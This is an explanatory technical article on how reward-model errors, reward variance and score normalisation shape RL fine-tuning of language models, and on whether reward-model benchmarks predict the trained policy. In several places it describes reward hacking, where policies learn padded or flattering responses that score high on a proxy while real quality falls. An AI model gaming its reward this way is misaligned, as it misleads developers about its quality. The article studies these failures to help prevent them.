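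If a team suspects a shortcut, such as its reward model giving answers higher scores for having bullet points, it can collect comparisons in which the worse answer has the bullet points. This takes less work than collecting written reasons and doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own reasoning. Written reasons are most useful for shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

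## How reward errors change a policy update

A reward model affects the policy only through its scores, whether the reasons behind them are good or bad. A wrong score can reinforce bad behaviour, make almost no difference or, in some cases, speed up learning. The effect depends on the policy as well as the score, because an error matters more on a response the policy gives often.

### From a score to a change in probability

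Imagine a policy that can give only a handful of responses to a prompt. It keeps one adjustable number for each response y, the *logit* θ_y, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / [sum of exp(θ_z) over all responses z]

Training tries to raise the average reward V, which is the sum of π(z) · r(z). Raising θ_y by a tiny amount d increases π(y) by π(y) · (1 − π(y)) · d and reduces every other π(z) by π(z) · π(y) · d. Adding up what this does to V gives the slope:

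∂V/∂θ_y = π(y) · r(y) − π(y) · V = π(y) · A(y)

Each update moves a response's logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. The logit rises if the advantage is positive and falls if it is negative, and it moves little if the policy rarely gives that response.

Suppose a policy can produce four responses. A is excellent, B is mediocre, C is useless, and D is useless but padded to look thorough. The policy produces A with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.60. If the correct scores are 1 for A, 0.6 for B, and 0 for C and D, the average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.41.

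| Response | Gold reward | Probability | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.0295 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.114 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | −0.41 | −0.123 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | −0.41 | −0.0205 |

A's advantage is three times B's, but B is twelve times as common, so B's push is almost four times A's. A response becomes more likely only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push, which is 0.032 here. A's push is just below that average, so A becomes slightly less likely at first, even though it is the best response and every score is correct.

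Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores B at 0. The average score drops to 0.05 and only A scores above it, so A immediately becomes more likely. Gold reward stays flat at first because probability moves from the mediocre B partly to A and partly to C and D.

If the reward model instead scores B correctly but is fooled by the padding and gives D a score of 1, D gets the same push as A (0.027). The initial gain in gold reward is only about 9% smaller than with correct scores. A general formula explains why the damage is so small:

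initial gain in gold reward = sum over responses of π(y)² · A_gold(y) · A_proxy(y)

Gold reward changes with each logit at the rate π · A_gold, and training moves that logit by π · A_proxy. The logit's contribution to the change in gold reward is the product of the two, so it is weighted by the probability squared. D has a probability of 0.05 and therefore a weight of 0.0025, while B has a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 0.36.

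The effect of scoring B at 0 reverses as training continues. If we repeat the exact update with a step size of 1, correct scores first drive the policy toward B, and A takes roughly 90 updates to reach a probability of 50%. With B scored at 0, A reaches 50% in about 20 updates. Gold reward in this run is lower than in the correctly scored run for about the first 15 updates, then higher.

When D is scored at 1, it has the same score and starting probability as A, so the probabilities of both rise together. Gold reward rises to about 0.55 after about 25 updates, then falls toward 0.5 as the policy's probability becomes split between the excellent response and the padded one. Proxy reward rises toward 1 throughout.

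| Scores | Gold reward at first | Gold reward later | Gold reward from the best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Rises quickly | Lingers near 0.6, then approaches 1 | 0.67 |
| B scored at 0 | Flat | Approaches 1 much sooner | 0.49 |
| D scored at 1 | Rises 9% more slowly | Peaks near 0.55, then falls to 0.5 | 0.56 |

The last column is for a developer who doesn't update the policy but samples four drafts from it and delivers the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. Scoring B at 0 is the worst error here, because four drafts usually don't include A, and B gets the same score as the useless responses. An error that speeds up training can therefore make the same reward model worse at choosing between drafts.

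### Which errors do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on how fast gold reward rises. It compares each response's proxy score with the policy's average proxy score before training, and the response's probability with that of the best response.

| Error | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's average | The response isn't the best one | Benign: the response doesn't gain probability |
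| A wrong score for a rare response | The initial policy almost never gives it | Benign: it hardly affects the updates |
| A low score for a mediocre response | Its gold reward is above average, and the policy gives it more often than the best response | Beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |
| A middling score for a bad response | The score is above average but below the best response's, and the policy gives it more often than the best response | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
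| A top score for a bad response | The score is higher than the best response's | Harmful: the policy can learn to prefer it |

The last row shows the familiar problem of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what the scores were meant to encourage. The error in the row above is easier to overlook because the reward model still ranks the best response first. With enough training, a policy would find that response, but the bad response can delay this for a long time.

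A "benign" error doesn't teach the policy anything wrong, but it can still slow training. If the reward model in the example scores C at 0.2, C still becomes less likely because its score is well below the policy's average of 0.47. But C is common, so gold reward rises 32% more slowly at first.

The guarantee about rare responses is also narrow. Shang and colleagues prove that training on proxy and gold rewards produces nearly the same policy if the two rewards differ only on a sufficiently improbable set of responses. How rare the set must be depends exponentially on training time. In the simplest case, each response has its own logit. If the scores are wrong by 1 point in that case, the whole set must start with a probability below about 1 in 220,000 to keep the two policies within 5% of each other in total probability after one unit of time. The padded response in the example starts at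 5%, which is far too common, and ends up at 50%.

Individual rarity is an even weaker protection in a language model, because similar responses share parameters. Shang and colleagues describe each response by a list of features φ(y), which gives a more general rule:

change in the logit of y = sum over responses z of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is large when responses z and y have similar features. If a reward model scores padded responses too highly, an update that makes one of them more likely also makes the others more likely. The effect of the error therefore depends on how often the policy pads its responses overall, even if each padded response is very rare.

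Shang and colleagues also use these categories to adjust ranking accuracy so that it overlooks some mistakes that are unlikely to do harm.

### Getting stuck on a mediocre response

The beneficial errors rest on a theorem about stalling. Its setting has one best response, one mediocre response and a set of bad ones. The policy trains either on the true rewards or on a version that gives the mediocre response the lowest score. If p is the initial probability of the best response, the time needed to get close to the highest gold reward is

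- at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the true rewards, and
- at most proportional to 1/p with the mediocre response scored low.

As p shrinks, the difference between these times grows without limit. This happens because, as in the example, the mediocre response is common, so its logit grows fastest and the best response loses probability. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, almost all its samples have the same reward, so their advantages are close to zero and learning nearly stops.

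The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows much more slowly than their difference. Making the best response a million times rarer multiplies the ratio by just under 3. The theorem's conditions are also strict. With the example's rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, it applies only if the best response starts with a probability below about 1 in 100,000 and the bad responses start with a combined probability of about 3% to 6%. But the policy can also stall at less extreme probabilities. In simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the mediocre response a starting probability of 50% and the best one 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy stalled in each case, and for longer when the best response was rarer.

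The theory also covers only one prompt at a time and a simple softmax policy without a KL penalty. It assumes that training uses exact averages rather than samples and takes infinitely small steps. The stalling theorem further assumes that responses share no features, so training on one does not generalize to another.

This last assumption matters a great deal in practice. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and best responses have opposing features, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best response. If their features are very similar, the policy may reach the best response only if the mediocre one gets a decent score. For example, a rough but sound proof should get some credit because it is probably a step toward a complete one, whereas a polite refusal to answer may not help the policy reach a better response.

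The theorem therefore does not justify lowering the reward for mediocre answers as a general rule. A developer would have to know which of them don't lead to better answers, and lowering their reward won't move a policy toward a better answer that it never samples.

### Partial credit for half-correct answers

Shang and colleagues tested this idea on a choice developers face when a program checks the answers. If a response meets one of a task's two requirements, developers can give it half a point or nothing.

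One experiment added two constraints to ordinary prompts, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two scoring rules. The first rule gave 0.5 for each constraint met. The second gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise, so it treated responses that met only one constraint just as the faulty reward model treated B.

When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both scoring rules tended to work. Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B showed similar patterns.

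With the uneven pair of constraints, however, all-or-nothing scoring worked in only about half of the runs on Qwen3-1.7B. In the others, the model learned neither constraint. Success depended on the model happening to produce enough fully correct responses early on, because a group of responses with no fully correct one gives the policy nothing to learn from. The researchers sampled 96 responses per prompt, far more than the four or eight in many experiments. If 1% of responses are fully correct, a group of 96 has a 62% chance of containing at least one, compared with 8% for a group of eight.

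With some other pairs of constraints, one was much easier at first, but the policy still learned both quickly with partial credit, while all-or-nothing scoring sometimes failed. The researchers selected pairs to illustrate different behaviours, so the results show that partial credit can cause a stall but not how often it does. Shang and colleagues point to other work in which fully correct answers were almost absent at first, and starting with partial credit before switching to all-or-nothing scoring worked better than using all-or-nothing scoring throughout. That seems a sensible default for hard tasks, since partial credit gets the policy to sometimes produce fully correct answers before the switch.

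### Scores that are right but too close together

A reward model can also slow training even when it ranks every response correctly. Suppose it scores responses A, B, C and D at 0.501, 0.5006, 0.5 and 0.5. The order is correct, but every advantage is a thousand times smaller than with the true rewards, so each response's contribution to the policy update is a thousand times smaller too.

*Reward variance* measures this spread. It is the average squared advantage of the responses that the policy gives to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance makes learning slow however accurate the reward model is. If t is the training time needed to raise the average reward on some prompt by γ, then

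t ≥ [min(1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8 L² J²)] · 1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, L is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and J is the greatest sensitivity of the policy's outputs to its parameters during training. The variance is that of the proxy scores under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The limit applies whether we measure progress by proxy reward, gold reward or any other reward on the same scale.

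Because of the cube root, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound is too loose to predict how long a real run will take, because with responses of up to 512 tokens, 8L² alone is about 2 million. It also doesn't guarantee fast learning when the variance is high. But Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the slope stays small for a while as the policy moves, so training can't suddenly speed up.

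Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model must score one good response far above the rest, but it can rank all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank 0.2% of pairs correctly. This is a constructed case, and they do not suggest that inaccuracy helps. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing the best of several responses.

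The stalling theorem describes another way the same problem can arise. In the four-response example, correct scores start with a variance of 0.098, about twice the 0.048 that results from scoring B at 0. Training is still slower with the correct scores, because their variance falls to about 0.02 after 40 updates as the policy concentrates on B. Measuring reward variance only before training would miss this drop.

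### The test on Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's labels, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which left every ranking correct.

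| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

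The perfectly accurate but compressed scores raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training schedule), one of the proxies even raised gold reward faster than the gold scores themselves did.

This is partly because the researchers put the scores on a common scale by dividing each scorer's rewards by their standard deviation across all prompts together. The variance in the table is therefore the share of a scorer's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For the gold scores, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which cancel when training subtracts each prompt's average. Those differences are harmless in themselves, but because the scaling fixes the total variance, they leave less of it for the differences the policy can learn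 from.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only six reward models, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly. That model alone pulls the correlation with accuracy down. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, reward variance by itself predicted the gain much less well.

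| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on other models' responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled to equal average variance | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, policy first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

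In the last experiment, all the reward models except the compressed one started with similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference between their results. The evidence supports checking both properties. Variance predicted well how fast the proxy reward rose, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98, but the proxy reward can rise quickly while the policy moves in the wrong direction.

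Accuracy mattered more in longer training. When Razin and colleagues kept training against proxy reward models, gold reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the gold scores directly, and it sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The problem was worst with reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. With more accurate reward models, the policy also typically moved less from its starting point to reach a given gold reward.

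### No single best reward model

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy gives. A reward model that distinguishes good legal advice from excellent legal advice is of little use for training a policy that gives only bad advice. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be much better than another for training some starting policies and much worse for training others, even if all the policies start with the same average gold reward.

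They then trained several policies against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in gold reward for three of them.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Training with RM-Tulu-V2-8B clearly gave the best results for Llama-3.2-1B but the worst for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version of the same model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Some of the other differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

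High reward variance alone does not make a reward model good for training. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses. Pythia-1B gained 0.474 in proxy reward from it but only 0.108 in gold reward, so a developer who judged these runs by the training curve would have picked the worst one.

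### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Compressed scores slow learning, but stretching them may not help. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, yet Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this didn't change their results. They warn that it also enlarges the noise in the updates. Adam, the optimiser they used, adjusts its step sizes to the typical size of recent updates, which cancels most of a uniform change in scale.

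GRPO stretches the scores separately for each prompt, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example. One group of three responses has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, the two groups have the same advantages, although the quality gap in the first is ten times larger. If the small differences are real, the division lets the policy learn from them. This would largely correct for a reward model that ranks responses correctly but scores them too close together.

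If the small differences are noise, the division makes the policy learn from noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as true quality plus an error, so the variance of the group's rewards is roughly the variance of true quality plus that of the error.

Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. On one prompt, the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1, so 99% of the variance in their rewards reflects real differences in quality. On another, true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so 99% of the variance is error. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards makes them about the same size on both prompts, whereas without the division the second prompt's would be about a tenth the size of the first's. The errors also determine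 which of the second prompt's responses have positive advantages, and some training methods try to protect against advantages that have the wrong sign as a result.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on this noise, measured as the squared error of GRPO's update on a prompt. For a fixed amount of randomness in the rewards, the limit is inversely proportional to both the reward variance and the number of responses sampled per prompt, so halving either one doubles it.

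Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with and without the division. Removing it raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6% and its creative-writing win rate on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%, with GPT-4o as the judge. On maths problems, where a program marked each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, a policy trained on graded rewards for open-ended tasks also improved faster without the division.

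The type of reward explains much of this pattern. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has eight responses, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it never scales one group's advantages much more than another's. With graded rewards, the standard deviation can be much closer to zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies a recommender whose reward is the share of people who named the suggested item. If one suggestion in a group matches a single person out of 40 and the rest match nobody, the division gives it the same advantage as if all 40 people had named it. One run with this reward diverged, with KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run, which used a different model and controlled response length, trained normally, so the divergence is a worst case rather than the usual result.

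Dividing by the standard deviation can also change what the policy learns without affecting which answers it ranks first. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, with a reward designed to be highest on average when the model reports its honest probability. The division made the forecasts too extreme and their scores progressively worse, but the accuracy of the top choice stayed about the same, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

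*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, found no significant difference in performance between normalising within each prompt's group, normalising across a larger batch and not normalising at all. This doesn't contradict the findings on learned reward models, because the Mistral models trained on problems with checkable answers, where the argument about noise implies that normalisation should have little effect.

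Algorithms differ in how they use the standard deviation of a group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Another option is to subtract each prompt's average reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (2025), a study of training tricks for reasoning models, found this more robust than dividing by each group's standard deviation.

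For a learned reward model, the batch-wide version looks like the better starting point. It corrects scores that are too small everywhere without enlarging the noise on prompts where the responses are about equally good. It doesn't fix a reward model that compresses its scores only on certain prompts. For those prompts, a developer first needs to find out whether the small differences are real, for example by asking people to compare some of the responses.

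### Early errors, late errors and the training curves

Early in training, the reward errors that matter most are those on responses the policy already gives often, because each response's effect on gold reward depends on the square of its probability. An error on a rare response matters later, and only if the reward model scores that response high enough for training to make it common. So a short trial run can show no problems even with a reward model that will eventually ruin the policy.

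| What the curves show | Likely cause | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and gold reward both barely rise, and scores for the same prompt are close together | Low reward variance | From the start |
| KL divergence grows but neither reward does | Noise, possibly enlarged by dividing by a small standard deviation | Usually from the start |
| Proxy reward rises, then levels off below the best scores the policy has sampled, while the spread of scores shrinks | The policy is stuck on a common response with a middling score | After the first quick gains |
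| Proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward peaks and falls | A bad response that was once rare has a top score | Late |
| Proxy reward rises while gold reward stays flat | Either the reward model is rewarding the wrong thing, or it is steering the policy away from mediocre responses | Early |

The proxy curve rises and flattens whether the plateau comes from a mediocre response or from a bad one that the reward model scores too highly. Gold reward would be moderate in the first case and low in the second, so someone has to read or score a sample of the responses to distinguish them. Someone should also check the samples when the gold curve is flat, as in the last row, because the run may be worth continuing if the best responses are becoming more common.

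Developers using GRPO should record the standard deviation of the raw scores before normalising them. The normalised advantages have the same spread whenever the scores differ at all, so a plot of them shows just as much variation when the policy has only noise left to learn from.

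## Testing a reward model before training with it

The most direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy against each one and ask people which policy they prefer. Few teams have the resources to do that for every candidate, so they usually test the reward models on existing responses. How informative such a test is depends on how the team plans to use the scores.

### What a benchmark score measures

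A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with responses already sorted into better and worse. In *RewardBench* (2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety, each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores both, and its ranking accuracy is the share of prompts where the chosen response scores higher. Random guessing would get about 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder than the original RewardBench by giving most prompts three rejected responses. The reward model has to score the chosen response above all three, so guessing earns only 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original, partly because each prompt requires more correct comparisons. A model that judges 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, ranks the chosen response above all three rejected ones only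 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

The table shows the scores of the reward model that led the ranking in 2025, with an average of 84.1.

| Part of the test | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong answer | 77.6 |
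| Safety | 450 | They comply or refuse when they shouldn't | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They drift off topic | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, on questions with several right answers | 81.2 |

The average counts all six parts equally, so each prompt about precise instructions counts three times as much as a prompt about focus. There are only 160 prompts about precise instructions, so the score of 66.3 on them is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Published scores aren't always comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties, uses 500 of the remaining prompts to develop its method and tests on the rest.

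Developers like ranking accuracy because it takes little compute and needs only preferences, not a gold score for every response. They can also measure it before choosing a policy, so it doesn't account for which responses the policy gives often. A reward model also gets the same credit whether it scores the preferred response slightly higher or much higher. Ties, where a prompt has several equally good answers, are a partial exception because the size of the gaps matters. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap between right answers such as "red" and "green".

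### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same language model and the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

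share of possible gain = [G(trained on proxy) − G(start)] / [G(trained on gold) − G(start)]

where G is the policy's average gold reward. They then compared this with the proxy's accuracy, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.75 when the proxy picked the best of several responses and 0.61 when it trained a policy with PPO. The most accurate proxy was a decent choice for PPO, but typically not the best one. Its policy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would have if it always came second.

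Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. This wouldn't happen if a proxy were simply the gold reward plus random noise. Suppose both are normally distributed, and let ρ² be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

and choosing responses that score 1 point higher on the proxy raises gold reward by ρ² points on average. That is 0.35 points at 70% accuracy, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%. Some of Wen and colleagues' pairings were far from this curve, and in some the gold reward fell as optimisation continued, which this kind of noise can't cause. These proxies probably favoured particular kinds of bad response, and optimisation found them.

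Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the finished policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring response to each prompt with a randomly chosen one, then trained a policy on those pairs with DPO. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

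Users would prefer the best of the nine policies to the worst only about 56% of the time, and four of the nine scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. Of all the measures tried, accuracy on earlier human votes from the same site predicted the results best, with a correlation of about 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. A reward model's accuracy on its worst categories of prompt predicted the policy's success better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any category where the reward model is inaccurate.

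That 0.77 is probably optimistic. Frick and colleagues compared many measures on only nine reward models, so the best measure may have scored highly partly by chance. Chatbot Arena also supplied the test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes, so the test matched the eventual use unusually well.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted how well it selected responses better than how well it trained a policy. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests, including maths, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the results was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8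 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. The problem was worst when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even if both came from the same base model. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu, although both derive from Llama 3.1 8B Base. Reward models also did badly when their training prompts differed greatly from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own policy rather than download the model itself. The experiment doesn't show why a shared starting point helps so much.

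The prompts in a benchmark can matter as much as its difficulty. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. They trained Tulu with GRPO against 17 reward models, then tested the policies on cultural questions in many languages. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results (r² above 0.6), while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10%. Since the reward models and policies were the same in both comparisons, the difference must come from the benchmarks. But GPT-4o both helped to build CARB and graded some of the policies' answers, so the match may look closer than it would have with human graders.

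Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models score the answer that suits a particular user above another good answer. In each of their 2,830 pairs, one answer covers what the user wanted and the other avoids it. The best reward model reached 76% accuracy in its strongest subject area. Accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the results of choosing the best of 16 responses and 0.37 with those of PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. But the comparison included only six reward models, and with six, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs, but this doesn't make up for having so few models.

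### Forgiving the errors that do no harm

Plain accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, including mistakes that hardly affect a policy update. Shang and colleagues therefore designed *harm-aware accuracy*, which takes the policy into account. For each prompt in the test set:

1. Sample several responses from the policy, score them and take the average, V.
2. Score the chosen response and the rejected ones.
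3. Award the point if the chosen response scores highest, as usual.
4. Otherwise, award it anyway if every rejected response scores below V.

In symbols, the reward model earns the point if

highest score among the rejected responses < max(score of the chosen response, V)

The last step forgives the benign errors described earlier, in which a response is ranked too high but still scores below the policy's average.

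In the earlier example of a policy with four responses, a reward model that scores the mediocre response 0 ranks it no higher than the useless ones. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this mistake, because the policy's average score is then 0.05 and the useless responses are below it. If the reward model instead gives the padded response a score of 1, the average is 0.46. The mistake then counts, because the padded response is well above average.

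The rule can be too lenient. If the reward model scores an excellent response below a bad one, and both below average, it still earns the point, even though training will make the excellent response rarer. An error that doesn't appear in the test pairs can also raise the reward model's test score. Suppose a reward model gives large bonuses for flattery and the policy flatters constantly. V will then be high, so in test pairs without flattery, almost any rejected response will score below it, and the reward model will get credit for nearly every one of those pairs.

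Shang and colleagues compared plain and harm-aware accuracy using 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model against each reward model three times with RLOO and measured the gold reward with ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than plain accuracy with the rise in gold reward, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. But its correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce didn't reliably help.

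These results are discouraging because the test conditions were favourable. The researchers measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, and used the same gold model to label the test pairs and grade the policies. They saw similar patterns with other prompts, another gold model and a GPT model as judge.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | How they used the scores | Who or what judged the result | Correlation with accuracy |
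|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Standard tests | Rough signal at the low end only |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | People | About 0.77 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | GRPO | Cultural tests and GPT-4o | Above 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | A language model with each user's criteria | 0.37 |
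| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Another reward model | Below 0.4 |

Chance alone could produce some of these differences. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. With nine, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from 0.2 to 0.95. Only the result for 113 reward models is precise, with a range of roughly 0.82 to 0.91.

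The choice of reward models probably explains more. Wen and colleagues' ten models differed only in how many labels were wrong, so little besides accuracy could explain the results. Public reward models also differ in their training data, starting point and spread of scores. Shang and colleagues used the same 13 with three families of language model, so at least half of their combinations paired a reward model with a policy from another family. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that this is a handicap. However, Zhang and colleagues also varied their reward models' starting points and still found a strong correlation. Frick and colleagues chose popular models with high RewardBench scores, and differences in score are less informative when all the candidates score well.

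A reward model's test accuracy is more informative when the test prompts match its intended use, as the comparison between CARB and M-RewardBench shows. As Wen and colleagues reworded more of their test prompts, accuracy predicted PPO results steadily less well, even when the meaning stayed the same. Matching prompts are not enough, though, because accuracy still predicted poorly in Shang and colleagues' study, where the prompts matched exactly.

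The stand-in for human judgement also affects what counts as success. A reward model trained to favour responses that chatbot users like may do badly on a maths test and well on Chatbot Arena. Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the policies, but their reward models had a relatively easy task. Each one only picked the best of 16 existing responses, and the policy then trained on a fixed dataset, so it couldn't find new responses that the reward model overrated.

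The length of training and the version of the policy that researchers report can hide or reveal differences between reward models. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy matters more in long runs than in short ones. Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their policies were free to exploit the reward model's errors. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of each policy. This makes sense for developers who would also choose the best version, but it hides any later decline, which may be one reason so many of the reward models in that study seemed equally good.

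Benchmark scores are good evidence for choosing a reward model that will select among responses. For training, they are a reason to reject very weak models, but poor evidence for preferring a model that scores 80 to one that scores 75.

### Different uses need different kinds of fidelity

To choose the best of several responses to a prompt, a reward model only has to score a good one highest. The gaps between scores and the order of the other responses don't matter.

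Filtering a dataset can require more than ranking the responses to each prompt correctly. That ranking is enough if the developer keeps the best two of eight responses to each prompt. But if the developer keeps every response that scores above 2, a score of 2 has to mean roughly the same thing on every prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because it only compares responses to the same prompt, and ordinary ranking benchmarks don't test for it.

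| Use | What the reward model must get right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several responses | Which response is at or near the top | The gaps, the order lower down, and the zero point of each prompt |
| Filtering with one cut-off | Whether a response is above or below the same standard on every prompt | The order among responses far from the cut-off |
| Training a policy | The order and relative gaps among responses the policy gives now and will learn to give | The zero point of each prompt, and many errors among below-average responses |

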